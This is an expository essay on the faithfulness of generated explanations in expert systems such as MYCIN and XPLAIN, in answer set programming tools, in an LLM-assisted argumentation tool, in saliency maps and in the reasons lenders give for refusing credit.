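Swartout claims that consistency between explanation and code "is assured". This holds for anything the program copies from its code while explaining, such as the 0.75 in the calcium check. But every generator also contains words a person wrote in advance, and these can stop matching the program just as canned text can.

### The prewritten parts of a generator

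Each of MYCIN's primitives needs an English phrase, and the phrase for `SAME` is essentially "is", as in "the gram stain of the organism is gramneg". Even in the original program, this wording was only roughly true. MYCIN stores each possible value with a certainty factor, and `SAME` succeeds if the certainty is above .2. A physician who reads that the stain "is" negative would probably not guess that a certainty of .3 is enough. Other conditions begin "It is definite that", so a careful reader might infer that a plain "is" means something weaker, but not how much weaker.

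Variable names are also prewritten text, because the Digitalis Advisor's explanations use basically the same names as its code. Suppose a programmer wants to reduce the dose for patients with low magnesium, which, like high calcium, increases sensitivity to digitalis. To save time, the programmer reuses the variable for high calcium. A patient with low magnesium and normal calcium would then get a report that the program had set "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75, which is the right number attributed to the wrong condition.

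MYCIN's question-answering routines make claims about the rule interpreter without reading its code. In one session that Scott and colleagues print, a user asked why MYCIN had ruled out Streptococcus. It replied that RULE033 required a coccus, that this was already known to be false, and "so the rule was never tried". The rule, the condition and the organism came from the program's records. A programmer wrote the last clause, knowing that the interpreter skips a rule once it has established that a condition is false. If someone removed this shortcut, the routine could still give the same answer about rules that the interpreter had tried. Scott and colleagues also considered giving the routines a stored description of the interpreter, but that description would also have had to be kept up to date.

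### A changed primitive

An error in one of these parts can spread far. Suppose a programmer wants MYCIN to give advice before all the laboratory results are in, so he changes `SAME` to succeed unless there is evidence against the value, but leaves its English phrase unchanged. MYCIN already had a primitive, `MIGHTBE`, that worked in roughly this way, and when it succeeded, the program treated the condition as fully certain. Suppose the program also does this when the new `SAME` succeeds.

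Suppose a patient's organism is a coccus, but the Gram stain result has not come back, so the physician answers UNKNOWN. RULE009 would fail for lack of evidence under the old `SAME`, but it succeeds under the new one, and MYCIN concludes with a certainty of .8 that the organism is Neisseria. If the physician asks for the rule, MYCIN still prints the same English, including the condition that the stain is negative, so she would reasonably assume that the program had some evidence about the stain.

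The error affects many other rules, because `SAME` is the most commonly used test in MYCIN's premises. One rule concludes Streptococcus if the stain is positive and the organism is a coccus that grows in chains. If this organism grows in chains, the missing stain satisfies that rule too. MYCIN can then print one explanation that requires a negative stain and another that requires a positive one. RULE156 concludes *E. coli* from six conditions, four of which have the plain "is" form: the site of the culture, the stain, the shape and the portal of entry. All four would now pass for a patient with no results.

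A physician might find the fault by asking how MYCIN had established the stain, since the trace shows that she answered UNKNOWN. But the programmers wrote the routine that answers such questions for a version of `SAME` that never passed without evidence, so its output here is hard to predict.

If each rule had its own prewritten explanation, the new `SAME` would make the same explanations false, and someone would have to correct them one at a time. In MYCIN, correcting one phrase would repair them all. But a mistake in the phrase itself would affect more rules in MYCIN. If someone reworded "is" as "is definitely", every rule that uses `SAME` would have a misleading explanation, whereas a mistake in a prewritten sentence would affect only one rule.

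The sample sessions mention rules numbered as high as 351, so a rough comparison can assume 350 canned explanations and 60 phrases for primitives. If each piece of text has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all the canned explanations are right is only 3 per cent, while the chance that all the phrases are right is 55 per cent. However, an explanation of RULE009 uses three primitives, so it has about a 3 per cent chance of containing a wrong phrase, compared with 1 per cent for a canned explanation.

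The shared phrases are therefore more likely to be entirely correct, but a typical explanation is not necessarily safer. The phrases should have fewer errors than assumed in this comparison, because one person can review 60 of them in an afternoon and users see the common ones constantly.

### Phrases attached to rules and proofs

Many newer systems still combine prewritten phrases with a record of the program's reasoning. Several use answer set programming, in which a programmer states rules and a general-purpose solver finds the sets of facts (called answer sets) that satisfy them. Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz (2020), in *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming*, describe xclingo, a tool that builds explanations from labels written beside the rules. This is one of their labels:

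```
%!trace_rule {"The relay has been damaged at %",I}
```

The programmer places the label above a rule that a power surge at time `I` damages the relay, an electrically operated switch. The second `%` in the label is a blank for the time. An ordinary solver ignores the whole label as a comment. xclingo gives each rule a marker that becomes true only if the rule fires. After the solver finishes, xclingo uses these markers to arrange the labels in a tree. For a circuit whose light has failed, the tree might show that the relay is not working because it was damaged, and that it was damaged by a power surge.

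The run determines which labels appear, how they fit together and what time fills the blank. The programmer chooses the rest of the wording. *Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (2023), a formal account of such explanations, proves that its method finds exactly the valid explanations of an answer set. A label in this account can be just the line number of a rule. The proof guarantees that the label belongs to a rule that fired, but it does not guarantee that an English sentence used as the label describes that rule correctly.

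xclingo's labels reduce this risk by mostly describing a rule's conclusion. "The relay has been damaged" stays true if someone edits the conditions, which can have labels of their own. Programmers can also attach a label to a fact instead of a rule and store such labels in a separate file, with versions for different languages or readers. This is convenient, but it brings back Swartout's original worry about text that people can edit independently of the code.

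Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, describe another system, s(CASP). Like MYCIN, it works backwards from a query, and its explanation is a translation of the resulting proof. The developer writes a phrase for each predicate, which is a property or relation that the program reasons about. *Automating UAV Flight Readiness Approval using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (2022), a paper on approving drone flights, includes a very simple one:

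```
#pred bird(X)::'@(X) is a bird'.
```

The program replaces `@(X)` with a name, such as Tweety. If a predicate has no phrase, s(CASP) uses a general pattern and prints something like "'bird' holds (for tweety)". This is clumsy, but the predicate's name is the only part a developer could have worded wrongly.

A handwritten phrase can be stronger than what the program has established. In an example about Bob's plans for the evening, the general pattern produces "there is no evidence that 'home' holds", while the developer's phrase produces "Bob does not stay at home". The difference is harmless here, but it would matter for a patient whose record doesn't mention pregnancy. If the developer had written "the patient is not pregnant", the explanation would present missing information as a medical finding.

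Arias and colleagues avoid this mistake in their largest example, a program that recommends treatment for chronic heart failure based on about 80 pages of rules. The program prints that there is "no evidence" that the patient is pregnant or planning to become pregnant, but its code contains only the symbol `pregnancy`. The developer's phrase adds the words about planning, which are accurate only if whoever fills in the patient's profile also uses the symbol for planned pregnancies. The phrases are also in separate files from the rules.

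Neither xclingo nor s(CASP) can detect a phrase that has become false. Moore and Paris, who rejected templates, would presumably reject xclingo's labels and s(CASP)'s phrases for this reason. That seems too harsh, since people edit the phrase for a predicate much less often than the rules that use it.

### Leaving steps out and leaving them in

An explanation can also mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Cabalar and colleagues' circuit has a rule that a power surge damages the bulb if the bulb has no protection. xclingo never displays negative conditions, so its explanation would be that a surge damaged the bulb. A technician who read this might replace the bulb without thinking to protect it.

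Cabalar and colleagues had a good reason for this design. If a light has stayed off for 20 steps, a complete explanation would have to list every combination of actions that could have turned it on but didn't happen. They argue that such facts explain why nobody turned the light on, which is a different question from why it is off.

Arias and colleagues compared how s(CASP) and xclingo explained choosing ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. Both listed the stage of the patient's heart failure, the diagnosis and a measurement of how well the heart was pumping. s(CASP) also reported that it had found no evidence of pregnancy or of a history of angioedema, a dangerous swelling that these drugs can cause. xclingo omitted these conditions, so a doctor could easily conclude that the program had not checked for them. The shorter displays in s(CASP) also omit such conditions unless someone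 turns on an extra option.

Printing everything has the opposite problem, as the Digitalis Advisor's report on a patient with myxedema shows. One record-keeping step stated that the "degradable conditions" had become hypokalemia (low potassium), hypoxemia (low blood oxygen), a heart muscle condition and potential potassium loss due to diuretics. This accurately described a list, but a hurried physician could mistake it for a description of the patient. The program included such steps because a computer needs explicit instructions for things a person does without thinking.

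One way to decide what to omit is to check whether changing a step could change the advice. Removing myxedema from the list of degradable conditions probably didn't change that day's dose, so the report could have left it out. A history of angioedema would have changed the choice of drug, so the doctor should see that the program checked for it. This test works for a few contraindications, but not for the example of the light, where too many unperformed actions could have changed the result.

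### Language models that reword a proof

A language model can turn a stiff proof into readable prose, but it introduces a source of error because its wording doesn't come from fixed phrases. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses a language model alongside a conventional reasoning engine. The engine works out which conclusions a set of rules and assumptions supports. Templates then produce the standard explanations, using a glossary that describes every symbol in plain language, so these explanations are available even without a language model.

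The model answers users' questions in a chat. It receives the engine's current results and excerpts from documents about the case, and it is instructed to treat the engine as the authority on what follows from the rules. Before displaying an answer, the server checks every citation and quotation against the documents. If a draft fails, the model tries once more. If that draft also fails, the user sees a notice instead of an answer.

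These checks compare the answer with the documents, not with the engine's reasoning. Bowers and colleagues accept a language model only if it reports the engine's results correctly on a set of test questions, but they describe no such check on each answer in ordinary use. Their main example is *Popov v. Hayashi*, in which two men claimed the same baseball. The court ordered an equal split of the proceeds from selling the ball, but the engine doesn't reach that conclusion in the tool's starting scenario. Because the documents include the court's ruling, a model could quote it accurately, pass the checks and still mislead the user about what the engine concluded.

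The tool includes one check on wording. When a user describes a new rule in plain English, the model proposes a formal version, and a second model call can warn that a description contradicts the formal content, though the user may ignore the warning. This could catch a bad glossary entry when someone first writes it. Neither xclingo nor s(CASP) has such a check.

A language model can also leave out steps when it explains a result. Colombo and Ceri (2025) warn of such "critical omissions" in *Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs*. In work with the Central Bank of Italy, they instead analyse business rules in advance to find a limited number of reasoning patterns, then generate text from those patterns. They report that the explanations are comparable in quality to a language model's and are guaranteed to be correct and complete. This guarantee presumably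 covers the steps of the inference. It can't ensure that the English name for a business term still matches how the bank uses the term. Someone would also have to repeat the analysis after changing the rules.

Additions are harder to spot than omissions because they may be true. If a model reworded the proof about ACE inhibitors, it might add that these drugs reduce the strain on the heart. The doctor would find this helpful, but she couldn't tell that the program had not used that fact. That part of the answer would be a reconstructive explanation mixed into a generated one.

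The systems divide the work as follows:

| System | What comes from the rules or the run | What people or a language model supply |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | The rules, values and certainty factors | Phrases for primitives and properties, and fixed answers about the interpreter |
| xclingo | Which rules fired, and the values in the blanks | The labels, and the choice of which steps to label |
| s(CASP) | The steps of the proof, including negative conditions | Phrases for predicates, and the level of detail |
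| ABDA-NL, standard explanations | The arguments, the attacks on them and which conclusions stand | The glossary and sentence templates |
| ABDA-NL, chat | The engine's results, which the model receives as input | The model's wording and choice of what to include |
| Colombo and Ceri's method | The reasoning patterns and the inference | Presumably the names of business terms |

### Changing the program to test its explanations

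Anyone who can edit the rules can test this division directly. The tester saves an explanation of one case, makes a single change to the program, regenerates the explanation and compares the two. It is best to write down beforehand which words ought to change. (Researchers run a similar kind of test on neural networks.) Different edits test different parts, and the likely results follow from how each system works:

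1. **Change a number.** If the calcium threshold goes from 10 to 11, the Digitalis Advisor's explanation changes with it. A canned explanation stays the same and fails.
2. **Remove a condition.** If someone deletes the heart-failure program's check for contraindications, s(CASP)'s explanation loses the corresponding lines, provided that it was displaying negative conditions. xclingo's explanation stays the same.
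3. **Change what a shared part means.** If `SAME` starts to accept missing evidence, MYCIN's English doesn't change. The same would happen in s(CASP) if staff began to record something different under `pregnancy`.
4. **Change something that has no effect on the advice.** The explanation should keep its meaning. If a programmer renamed the Advisor's calcium variable `FACTOR7`, the dose would be the same, but the explanation would no longer make sense to a physician.

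ABDA-NL makes the second kind of edit easy. A user can suspend an assumption or a rule, and before the user confirms, the tool shows which conclusions would change. In the baseball case, switching on an assumption about fairness changes the equal split from a conclusion the engine can't reach to an undecided one, and the explanation should change accordingly. However, suspending a rule doesn't test the glossary, because every description stays the same.

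Testing the chat takes more care because a language model may word the same answer differently each time. The tester should ask the question several times before making the edit, to see how much the answers vary without it, and then compare the answers' claims rather than their wording. For the baseball case, a good test is to ask, before and after switching on the fairness assumption, whether the engine supports an equal split.

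Passing the first test shows only that the number comes from the code, and the sentence around it could still be wrong. Failures are more informative because they identify words that should have changed but didn't, which a person must reread whenever someone edits that part of the program. For MYCIN, these words would include the phrases for its 60 primitives, the names of its medical properties and the fixed answers in its question-answering routines.

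## Whether generated text can give reasons as well as steps

A generator could pass all these tests and still not give a physician a reason for the advice. The Digitalis Advisor's account of the calcium check is accurate but omits the medical connection between calcium and digitalis. Better templates wouldn't supply that connection, because the code doesn't contain it either.

### How the reasons get lost

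Whoever designed the calcium check presumably knew that high calcium and digitalis both increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over its pace. The programmer then wrote down only the resulting step, which is enough for the program to run. Swartout calls this lost reasoning "compiled out".

His comparison with a baker who doesn't know what baking powder does shows why the loss is easy to miss. The cake still rises, and the baker has trouble only when something changes, such as when the baking powder runs out and someone suggests yeast. A physician with an unusual patient is in a similar position. If she knows the reason for the calcium check, she can judge whether it applies to him; otherwise she can only accept or override the check.

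The missing reasoning also limits how a generator can describe the program. When a user asked the old Advisor how it checked sensitivities, it listed seven steps. Six named a condition to check, such as calcium or advanced age, and the last computed a factor. The list omitted what the program would do about a sensitivity and why these six conditions counted as sensitivities. At the next level of detail, the generator could print only thresholds and factors. A physician would probably want a description between these two levels, such as that the program looks for conditions with the same dangerous effects as digitalis, but no line of the code corresponds to that description.

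Programmers return to canned text because of this gap. The quickest way to supply a missing reason in a finished program is to type it in, as the programmer did for the 1977 Advisor's passage on regular heart rhythms.

Swartout considered a program that would analyse finished code and work out the principles behind it. He found the idea enticing because such an analyser might explain programs that were not designed to be explained. But it would need about as much medical knowledge as it takes to write the program, and its conclusions could be ambiguous, because a programmer worried about the kidneys might have written the same calcium check as one worried about the heart's rhythm.

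### How XPLAIN derives the calcium check

In XPLAIN, the developer describes the field of medicine first, reversing the usual order of work. An automatic programmer called the Writer then uses that description to write the advice program and records how it did so. The Writer finishes before any physician uses the program.

One part of the description is the domain model, which holds facts of the kind that medical students learn in lectures. These are the ones that matter for calcium:

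```
increased digitalis    -> increased automaticity
increased calcium      -> increased automaticity
decreased potassium    -> increased automaticity
increased automaticity -> change to ventricular fibrillation
```

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers instead of pumping blood. The model labels this change as dangerous but contains no instructions for avoiding it. Instructions come from the domain principles, which are general methods with blanks. The principle for drug sensitivities looks roughly like this:

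```
Goal:       anticipate toxicity from a DRUG
Rationale:  a FINDING causes a DANGEROUS CHANGE, and
            more of the DRUG causes the same change
Method:     if the FINDING is present, reduce the dose;
            otherwise, maintain the dose
```

The rationale is in effect a definition of a drug sensitivity, and it mentions neither calcium nor digitalis.

The Writer starts with the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into smaller goals. When it reaches the goal of anticipating toxicity, it selects this principle and tries to match the definition against the model. Increased calcium and decreased potassium both match because each, like digitalis, leads through automaticity to fibrillation. Further conditions exclude the increased level of the drug itself and keep a finding from being counted more than once if it causes several dangerous changes. They also require the harm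 from the finding and the drug together to be at least the sum of their separate effects.

For each match, the Writer copies the method and fills in the blanks. The copy for calcium is an instruction to reduce the digitalis dose if serum calcium is increased and otherwise to maintain it. The Writer then breaks "reduce the dose" and the other steps into smaller ones until it reaches operations built into the system, such as multiplication.

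The Writer treats deciding what to do for a patient with both calcium and potassium problems as another goal, because the separate checks don't settle it. The principle it uses puts the checks in sequence, so the patient's dose is reduced twice. The Writer first consults the model to confirm that neither condition causes the other, since otherwise the program would reduce the dose twice for a single underlying problem. The principle also requires each reduction to be a multiplication, because a series of subtractions could produce a negative dose.

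The record of this work is a tree of goals, with "administer digitalis" at the top, "anticipate toxicity" below it, then the calcium check, and the basic operations of the finished program at the bottom. XPLAIN also saves the facts that matched each definition.

### The answer to "why?"

When the program asks for the calcium level, the physician can type "why?". The explanation routines find the current step in the tree and compose an answer from the goal above it, the saved facts and the step itself. In Swartout's sample session, the user has already asked the same question about potassium, and the answer about calcium has three parts:

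| Part of the answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| "The system is anticipating digitalis toxicity" | The goal above the calcium check |
| Increased calcium "also causes increased automaticity" | The facts that matched the definition of a sensitivity |
| If the program observes increased calcium, it reduces the dose, "as with" decreased potassium | The method, with its blanks filled in |

The old Advisor couldn't have produced the middle part. XPLAIN omits the rest of the causal chain, from automaticity to fibrillation, only because the user had just read it in the answer about potassium. It makes the comparison with potassium because it keeps track of what it has already explained. A writer could put the same comparison in a canned passage, but it would puzzle anyone who hadn't asked about potassium first.

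XPLAIN can also describe the principle instead of the individual checks. It then prints that it considers findings that cause the same dangerous change as increased digitalis, and that it reduces the dose if one of them is present. Finally, it lists the findings: high calcium, low potassium and damage to the heart muscle. The old Advisor lacked this level of description.

The routines handle record-keeping better too. A developer can mark a step in a principle as of interest only to programmers, and every copy the Writer makes carries the mark. The routines then leave those steps out of explanations for physicians. Without the Writer, someone would have to mark each step of the finished program separately.

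### Adding one fact

The old Advisor checked for hypoxemia (low blood oxygen), but the version that XPLAIN wrote does not. According to Swartout, a developer could easily add such sensitivities by putting the appropriate causal links in the model. If a developer adds the fact that hypoxemia increases automaticity and runs the Writer again, the definition of a sensitivity will match one more finding, and the new program will check for hypoxemia. A physician who asks about the check will get an answer that contains the new fact. In the old Advisor, a programmer would have added the check by writing a new procedure, which would have worked just as well if nobody had added a reason.

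Removing a fact should work the same way. If the developer deleted the link between calcium and automaticity, the next version of the program would have no calcium check to explain. This is a more demanding test than changing a threshold, because it shows whether the stated reason affected the advice. With a separate explainer such as REX, deleting a fact from the explainer's knowledge could change the explanation but not the advice.

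It is less clear how often a single fact would be enough. A hypoxemia check would also need a reduction factor and a way to tell whether the patient has the condition. When Swartout extended XPLAIN to recognise digitalis poisoning that had already begun, he had to add facts and write several new principles.

That extension still gives his claim some support. He left the Writer's method unchanged and reused much of the model. A single principle covered three groups of warning signs, from those highly specific to digitalis to those with many other possible causes. But he doesn't report making a series of routine revisions and counting how many needed only a new fact, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

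### What the explanation is faithful to

MYCIN's explanations are faithful if they match its rules. XPLAIN's answers to "why?" have to meet a stronger requirement. They must match the program's derivation, so the fact about calcium must be the one that led the Writer to create the check. The finished program doesn't use this fact when it doses a patient. The fact explains why the check was written into the program, much as a human programmer's reason would.

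Editing the derived code by hand can again create a mismatch between the program and its explanations. The program's basic operations are at the bottom of the tree, but the answer to "why?" comes from higher up. Suppose a programmer changes the calcium factor from 0.8 to 1 in the finished code and doesn't run the Writer again. The program no longer lowers the dose, but its answer would presumably still describe a reduction, because the goal above the multiplication hasn't changed. To prevent this, developers would have to make every change in the model or the principles rather than in the derived code.

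XPLAIN can't always give reasons for a program's steps, because the Writer may be unable to produce some parts of the program. Developers can write those parts by hand, and XPLAIN can translate them into English, but it has no derivation from which to justify them. Swartout presented his method as an extension of canned text and code translation, and he thought XPLAIN could easily be modified to include canned text.

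An explanation can also match its program exactly and still be wrong, because both can come from the same false model. If a developer entered the potassium link backwards, so that increased potassium raised automaticity, the Writer would produce a program that cut the dose for patients with high potassium and ignored those with low potassium. A physician who asked why would get a fluent answer that gave a false cause.

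She would at least have a chance of catching the mistake, because the answer includes the false claim. If the old Advisor had contained the same error, its generated text would have shown only that high potassium lowers the dose, and she might have assumed the programmers knew something she didn't.

Stating causes explicitly can expose mistakes before anyone uses the program. The old Advisor treated myxedema, the thyroid condition, as a sensitivity. While building the new model, Swartout realised that myxedema's effect did not add to those of the other sensitivities as the principle required. He went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. The program should therefore have accounted for myxedema when calculating how quickly the patient excretes the drug.

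The old Advisor's reports had always described the myxedema step accurately, but that didn't reveal the error. A specialist who added a canned reason could easily have repeated the mistake by writing that an underactive thyroid makes patients more sensitive. People, rather than the Writer, found the problem when they had to state how myxedema was supposed to cause harm.

### Questions that still have no answer

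XPLAIN can explain why it lowers the dose but not why it lowers it by a particular amount. In one sample session, the patient's calcium is 13 and the threshold is 11, so the program multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 and gets 0.20. It can print this formula with every number labelled. But the causal links in the model have no numerical weights, and when the Writer needs a constant, it prompts the developer for one. A physician who wanted to know why the factor was 0.8 instead of 0.7 would get no medical reason, which is a serious omission because the drug is easy to overdose.

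The program also can't explain the checks the Writer made before combining the reductions. Swartout had regarded these checks as mainly a matter for programmers. He then conceded that whether the effects of two conditions add up is a medical question, which a physician should be able to get answered.

The program also cannot indicate how much its advice matters. It might recommend withholding digitalis for three hours and then giving 0.25 milligrams. If it is 11 at night, a physician who follows this exactly will wake the patient at two in the morning. A difference of a few hours is unimportant because digitalis stays in the body for a long time, but the program cannot explain this.

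Every chain of reasons has to stop somewhere. XPLAIN doesn't justify the principle that a patient should get less of a drug when something else adds to its danger, and few physicians would ask it to. The stopping point is more questionable in an example from XPLAIN's successor, Explainable Expert Systems. Paris's final report on the project, *Explainable Expert Systems*, includes a session with the Program Enhancement Advisor, which recommends replacing SETQ with SETF in Lisp. When the user asks why, the program replies that the replacement makes the code easier to maintain. When the user asks why again, it replies that such changes "are defined as" those that introduce a command with a more general use.

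The second reply reports a definition that a developer put into the knowledge base, although it looks like a reason. The definition provides no evidence about whether more general commands make code easier to maintain, which depends on programmers and their work. Paris acknowledges that some readers will disagree with this example and thinks this makes it more important to show them the rationale. She is right that users can dispute a reason only if they can see it, but a user who doesn't already have a view may take the definition for an established fact.

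### The price of stating the reasons first

A conventional program needs only one rule to give this advice: replace SETQ with SETF. Explainable Expert Systems derives it from a general plan for improving a program. The plan leads to the goal of applying changes that enhance maintainability, but the system has no plan for that goal, so it has to restate it:

1. It divides the changes into those that it can find by looking at a single expression and those that involve several places in the code.
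2. For the first group, it replaces "enhance maintainability" with the definition about more general use.
3. It looks up the individual changes that fit the definition and finds two, one of which is SETQ to SETF.

To make this possible, a developer has to describe programs, changes, variables, storage locations and commands. Paris lists 11 facts as a sample of what the system needs, not counting the plans. The same facts support other recommendations and let the system define its terms, so the work per recommendation should fall as the program grows. But most of the work comes at the start, when the developer mainly wants to know whether the program gives good advice.

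Swartout originally planned to write the record of reasons by hand because he feared that an automatic programmer like the Writer would be too hard to build. He came to think that a computer with enough knowledge to understand and explain a program would need little more to write it. If he was right, a developer can't save much work by leaving out the Writer, because most of the effort goes into collecting and organising the knowledge.

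His own test was fairly easy, though. He set aside several standard problems of automatic programming, including how to choose between different ways of writing the same step and how to recover from dead ends. He also didn't finish the new Advisor, which still lacked routines for judging whether the patient had improved, adjusting the dose in response and modelling how the body excretes the drug. He saw no major obstacle to adding them, but nobody had shown that the method could produce a complete advisor.

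The successor's record is also limited. Paris describes its explanations as "always guaranteed to be accurate" because the system generates them from its knowledge bases. This is reasonable as a claim that the explanations won't drift from what the program uses, but it doesn't hold if a fact or definition in the knowledge bases is mistaken. The systems she lists were all demonstration-sized: the Lisp advisor, a prototype built with DEC for diagnosing faults in computer networks, and a prototype built with Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles for cardiologists in intensive care. Other institutions reused the part that plans explanations, which suggests they found it easier to adopt than the whole framework.

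That fits the report by Barzilay and colleagues that developers were slow to adopt such frameworks. Their report alone is not conclusive, because they gave no figures and were proposing an alternative.

Wick judged that XPLAIN's explanations suited the knowledge engineer best. This is harder to accept for the calcium answer, which gives a physician the medical connection she was missing. The judgement fits some of the other output better. When a user asks for an overview of how the program assesses toxicity, it prints that it assesses the highly specific, moderately specific and non-specific findings and then combines the assessments. Swartout doesn't report a trial of XPLAIN with physicians, so we can't tell from the sample sessions which answers physicians would have found useful.

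For an isolated rule, such as the one against giving tetracycline to young children, a prewritten sentence about discoloured teeth takes much less work than a model of how teeth develop, and a specialist can reread it whenever the rule changes. Deriving the program makes more sense when many checks share a reason. XPLAIN derived its checks for calcium, potassium and heart muscle damage from one principle, and Swartout expected the same principle to work for other drugs, given a model of their effects.

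## Whether the argument applies to learned models

XPLAIN could give a reason for its calcium check because the Writer kept a record of how it had derived the check from stated medical facts. A program that learns its behaviour from data has no such record. Suppose a hospital replaced the Digitalis Advisor with a neural network trained on thousands of past patients and the doses that had suited them. A neural network is a long series of simple calculations that depend on numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the examples. Nobody types in a calcium threshold of 10. If the network gives lower doses to patients with high calcium, many weights contribute to that tendency, and the same weights affect the doses of other patients.

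A routine like Swartout's could print the network's weights accurately, but no single weight has a medical meaning, so a physician could not use the list. Developers usually explain learned models with a second process, which analyses the model's behaviour or takes measurements inside it and produces something a person can read. This process differs from a reconstructive explainer like REX because it normally has no medical knowledge of its own, but it can make the same error of describing steps the program never took.

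Prewritten text is also harder to maintain for a learned model. Retraining can change every weight at once, so the hospital would have to recheck every claim about the network, not just the passages about edited rules, as it could with a rule-based program.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Some learned models are easy to read. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should use such models when a decision matters, instead of training an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. In one of her examples, CORELS, an algorithm that searches data for if-then patterns, produced three rules that use only age and the number of past crimes to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Rudin reports that these rules are as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary model with more than 130 inputs that US courts use widely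 in bail and parole decisions.

Swartout's argument applies unchanged to the three rules. A program could translate them into English, as MYCIN did with its own rules, but it couldn't give reasons for them, because CORELS finds patterns in past arrests without using facts about causes.

Rudin objects to explaining an opaque model because the explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so the simpler model must be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong in one case out of ten, a defendant cannot know whether the explanation of his own case is wrong.

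Even a good imitation of a model can misdescribe how that model works. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history and never uses race. Both factors are correlated with race in the data Rudin studied, so a second model could predict the first one's outputs fairly well from race and give race as the reason. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it claimed that COMPAS depended on race. ProPublica had fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, but COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

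Her argument about imitation is too broad if it covers every kind of explanation, because it assumes that an explanation has to stand in for the whole model. MYCIN's explanation of its reasoning about one patient was faithful, even though it could not have replaced MYCIN. A statement about an opaque model can also be partial and true, for example that a defendant's score would have been lower with one fewer past arrest. Anyone with access to the model can check that by running it again with that one change.

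The main reply to Rudin is that readable models don't perform well enough on some tasks. She calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict, and for data in tables with meaningful columns her evidence is fairly good. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1 per cent of each other on the same data. Reading the models helped her team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. Digitalis dosing also depends on a few measurements, so a hospital should probably try a readable model first.

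Rudin accepts that deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, greatly improved image recognition, but she argues that developers can make even those networks partly readable without losing accuracy. The reply is most convincing for language models, since nobody has found a readable set of rules that can hold a conversation or write software as well as they do. Rudin was writing about high-stakes decisions such as bail, where that difficulty seldom arises.

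People can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to account for that separately, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. Those judges are in the same position as a physician who can't tell whether the Advisor has already reduced the dose for calcium.

### Scrambling the weights

For networks that classify images, a common second process is a saliency method, which produces a map highlighting the parts of the image that supposedly mattered most to the answer. In 2018, many researchers judged these maps by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested them in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by damaging the network and checking whether the map changed, much as a tester might change MYCIN's `SAME` and regenerate an explanation.

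The simplest saliency method uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for a label would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a tiny model with two inputs, the calculation is easy to follow:

```
score    = w1*x1 + w2*x2
gradient = (w1, w2)
```

The explanation here consists of the weights, so changing the weights changes the explanation. In a large network, the gradient describes only how small changes to one image affect the score, and it often looks noisy. Other methods alter the calculation to get a cleaner picture. Guided backpropagation, for example, discards negative values as it works back from the score to the pixels.

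Adebayo and colleagues ran two tests. In one, they replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the image, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the other, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network on them. This network could memorise the shuffled labels, but it did no better than guessing on new images because the labels were unrelated to the pictures. If a map stayed the same in either test, it could not be showing what the original network had learned.

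| Method | Result in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Passed: the map changed |
| GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer of the network | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Failed: the map hardly changed when the weights were random |
| Guided GradCAM, a combination of the two methods above | Failed |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient multiplied by input | Mixed: the signs of the values changed, but the picture still looked much the same |

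The mixed results show why looking at the maps was a poor test. With integrated gradients, a viewer could still make out the shape of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network. The methods that failed produced maps much like those of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using any trained model. Such a map has the main weakness of canned text, because it stays the same when the program changes. The failures also mattered in practice, because other researchers had already used guided backpropagation in a system for finding shadows in ultrasound images.

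Later work supported some of these results and corrected others. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradient calculation unmodified do respond to random weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. The researchers made images that each contained more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. On these images, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the test. Guided backpropagation's maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from the maps of a random network. Its failure in 2018 may therefore have had as much to do with the images as with the method.

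Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights. The map could still highlight the wrong part of the image, and for ordinary photographs nobody has a correct map to compare it with. Even a correct map would explain very little. Rudin shows two maps of the evidence in one photograph of a dog, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

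### Reasons for refusing credit

Millions of credit applicants receive prewritten explanations of automated decisions. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns down an application to give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, includes sample forms with a checklist of reasons, such as insufficient income. A loan officer who refused an application because the income was too low could tick that box, but when a model makes the decision, the lender has to work out which reason on the list matches it.

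Prewritten reasons can mislead applicants even if every phrase on the form is clear. Suppose a lender starts making decisions with a model trained on customers' purchases but keeps its old checklist of reasons. The model turns down an applicant mainly because of the shops she uses. The checklist has no box for that, so the lender's software ticks "insufficient income". She finds a better-paid job, reapplies and is refused again.

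The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published two circulars on such cases. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau took the position that lenders had to give specific reasons for credit decisions, however complex the algorithm behind them. In the second circular (CFPB, 2023), it said that lenders using AI could not rely on the sample checklist when its reasons did not "accurately or specifically identify" the real ones.

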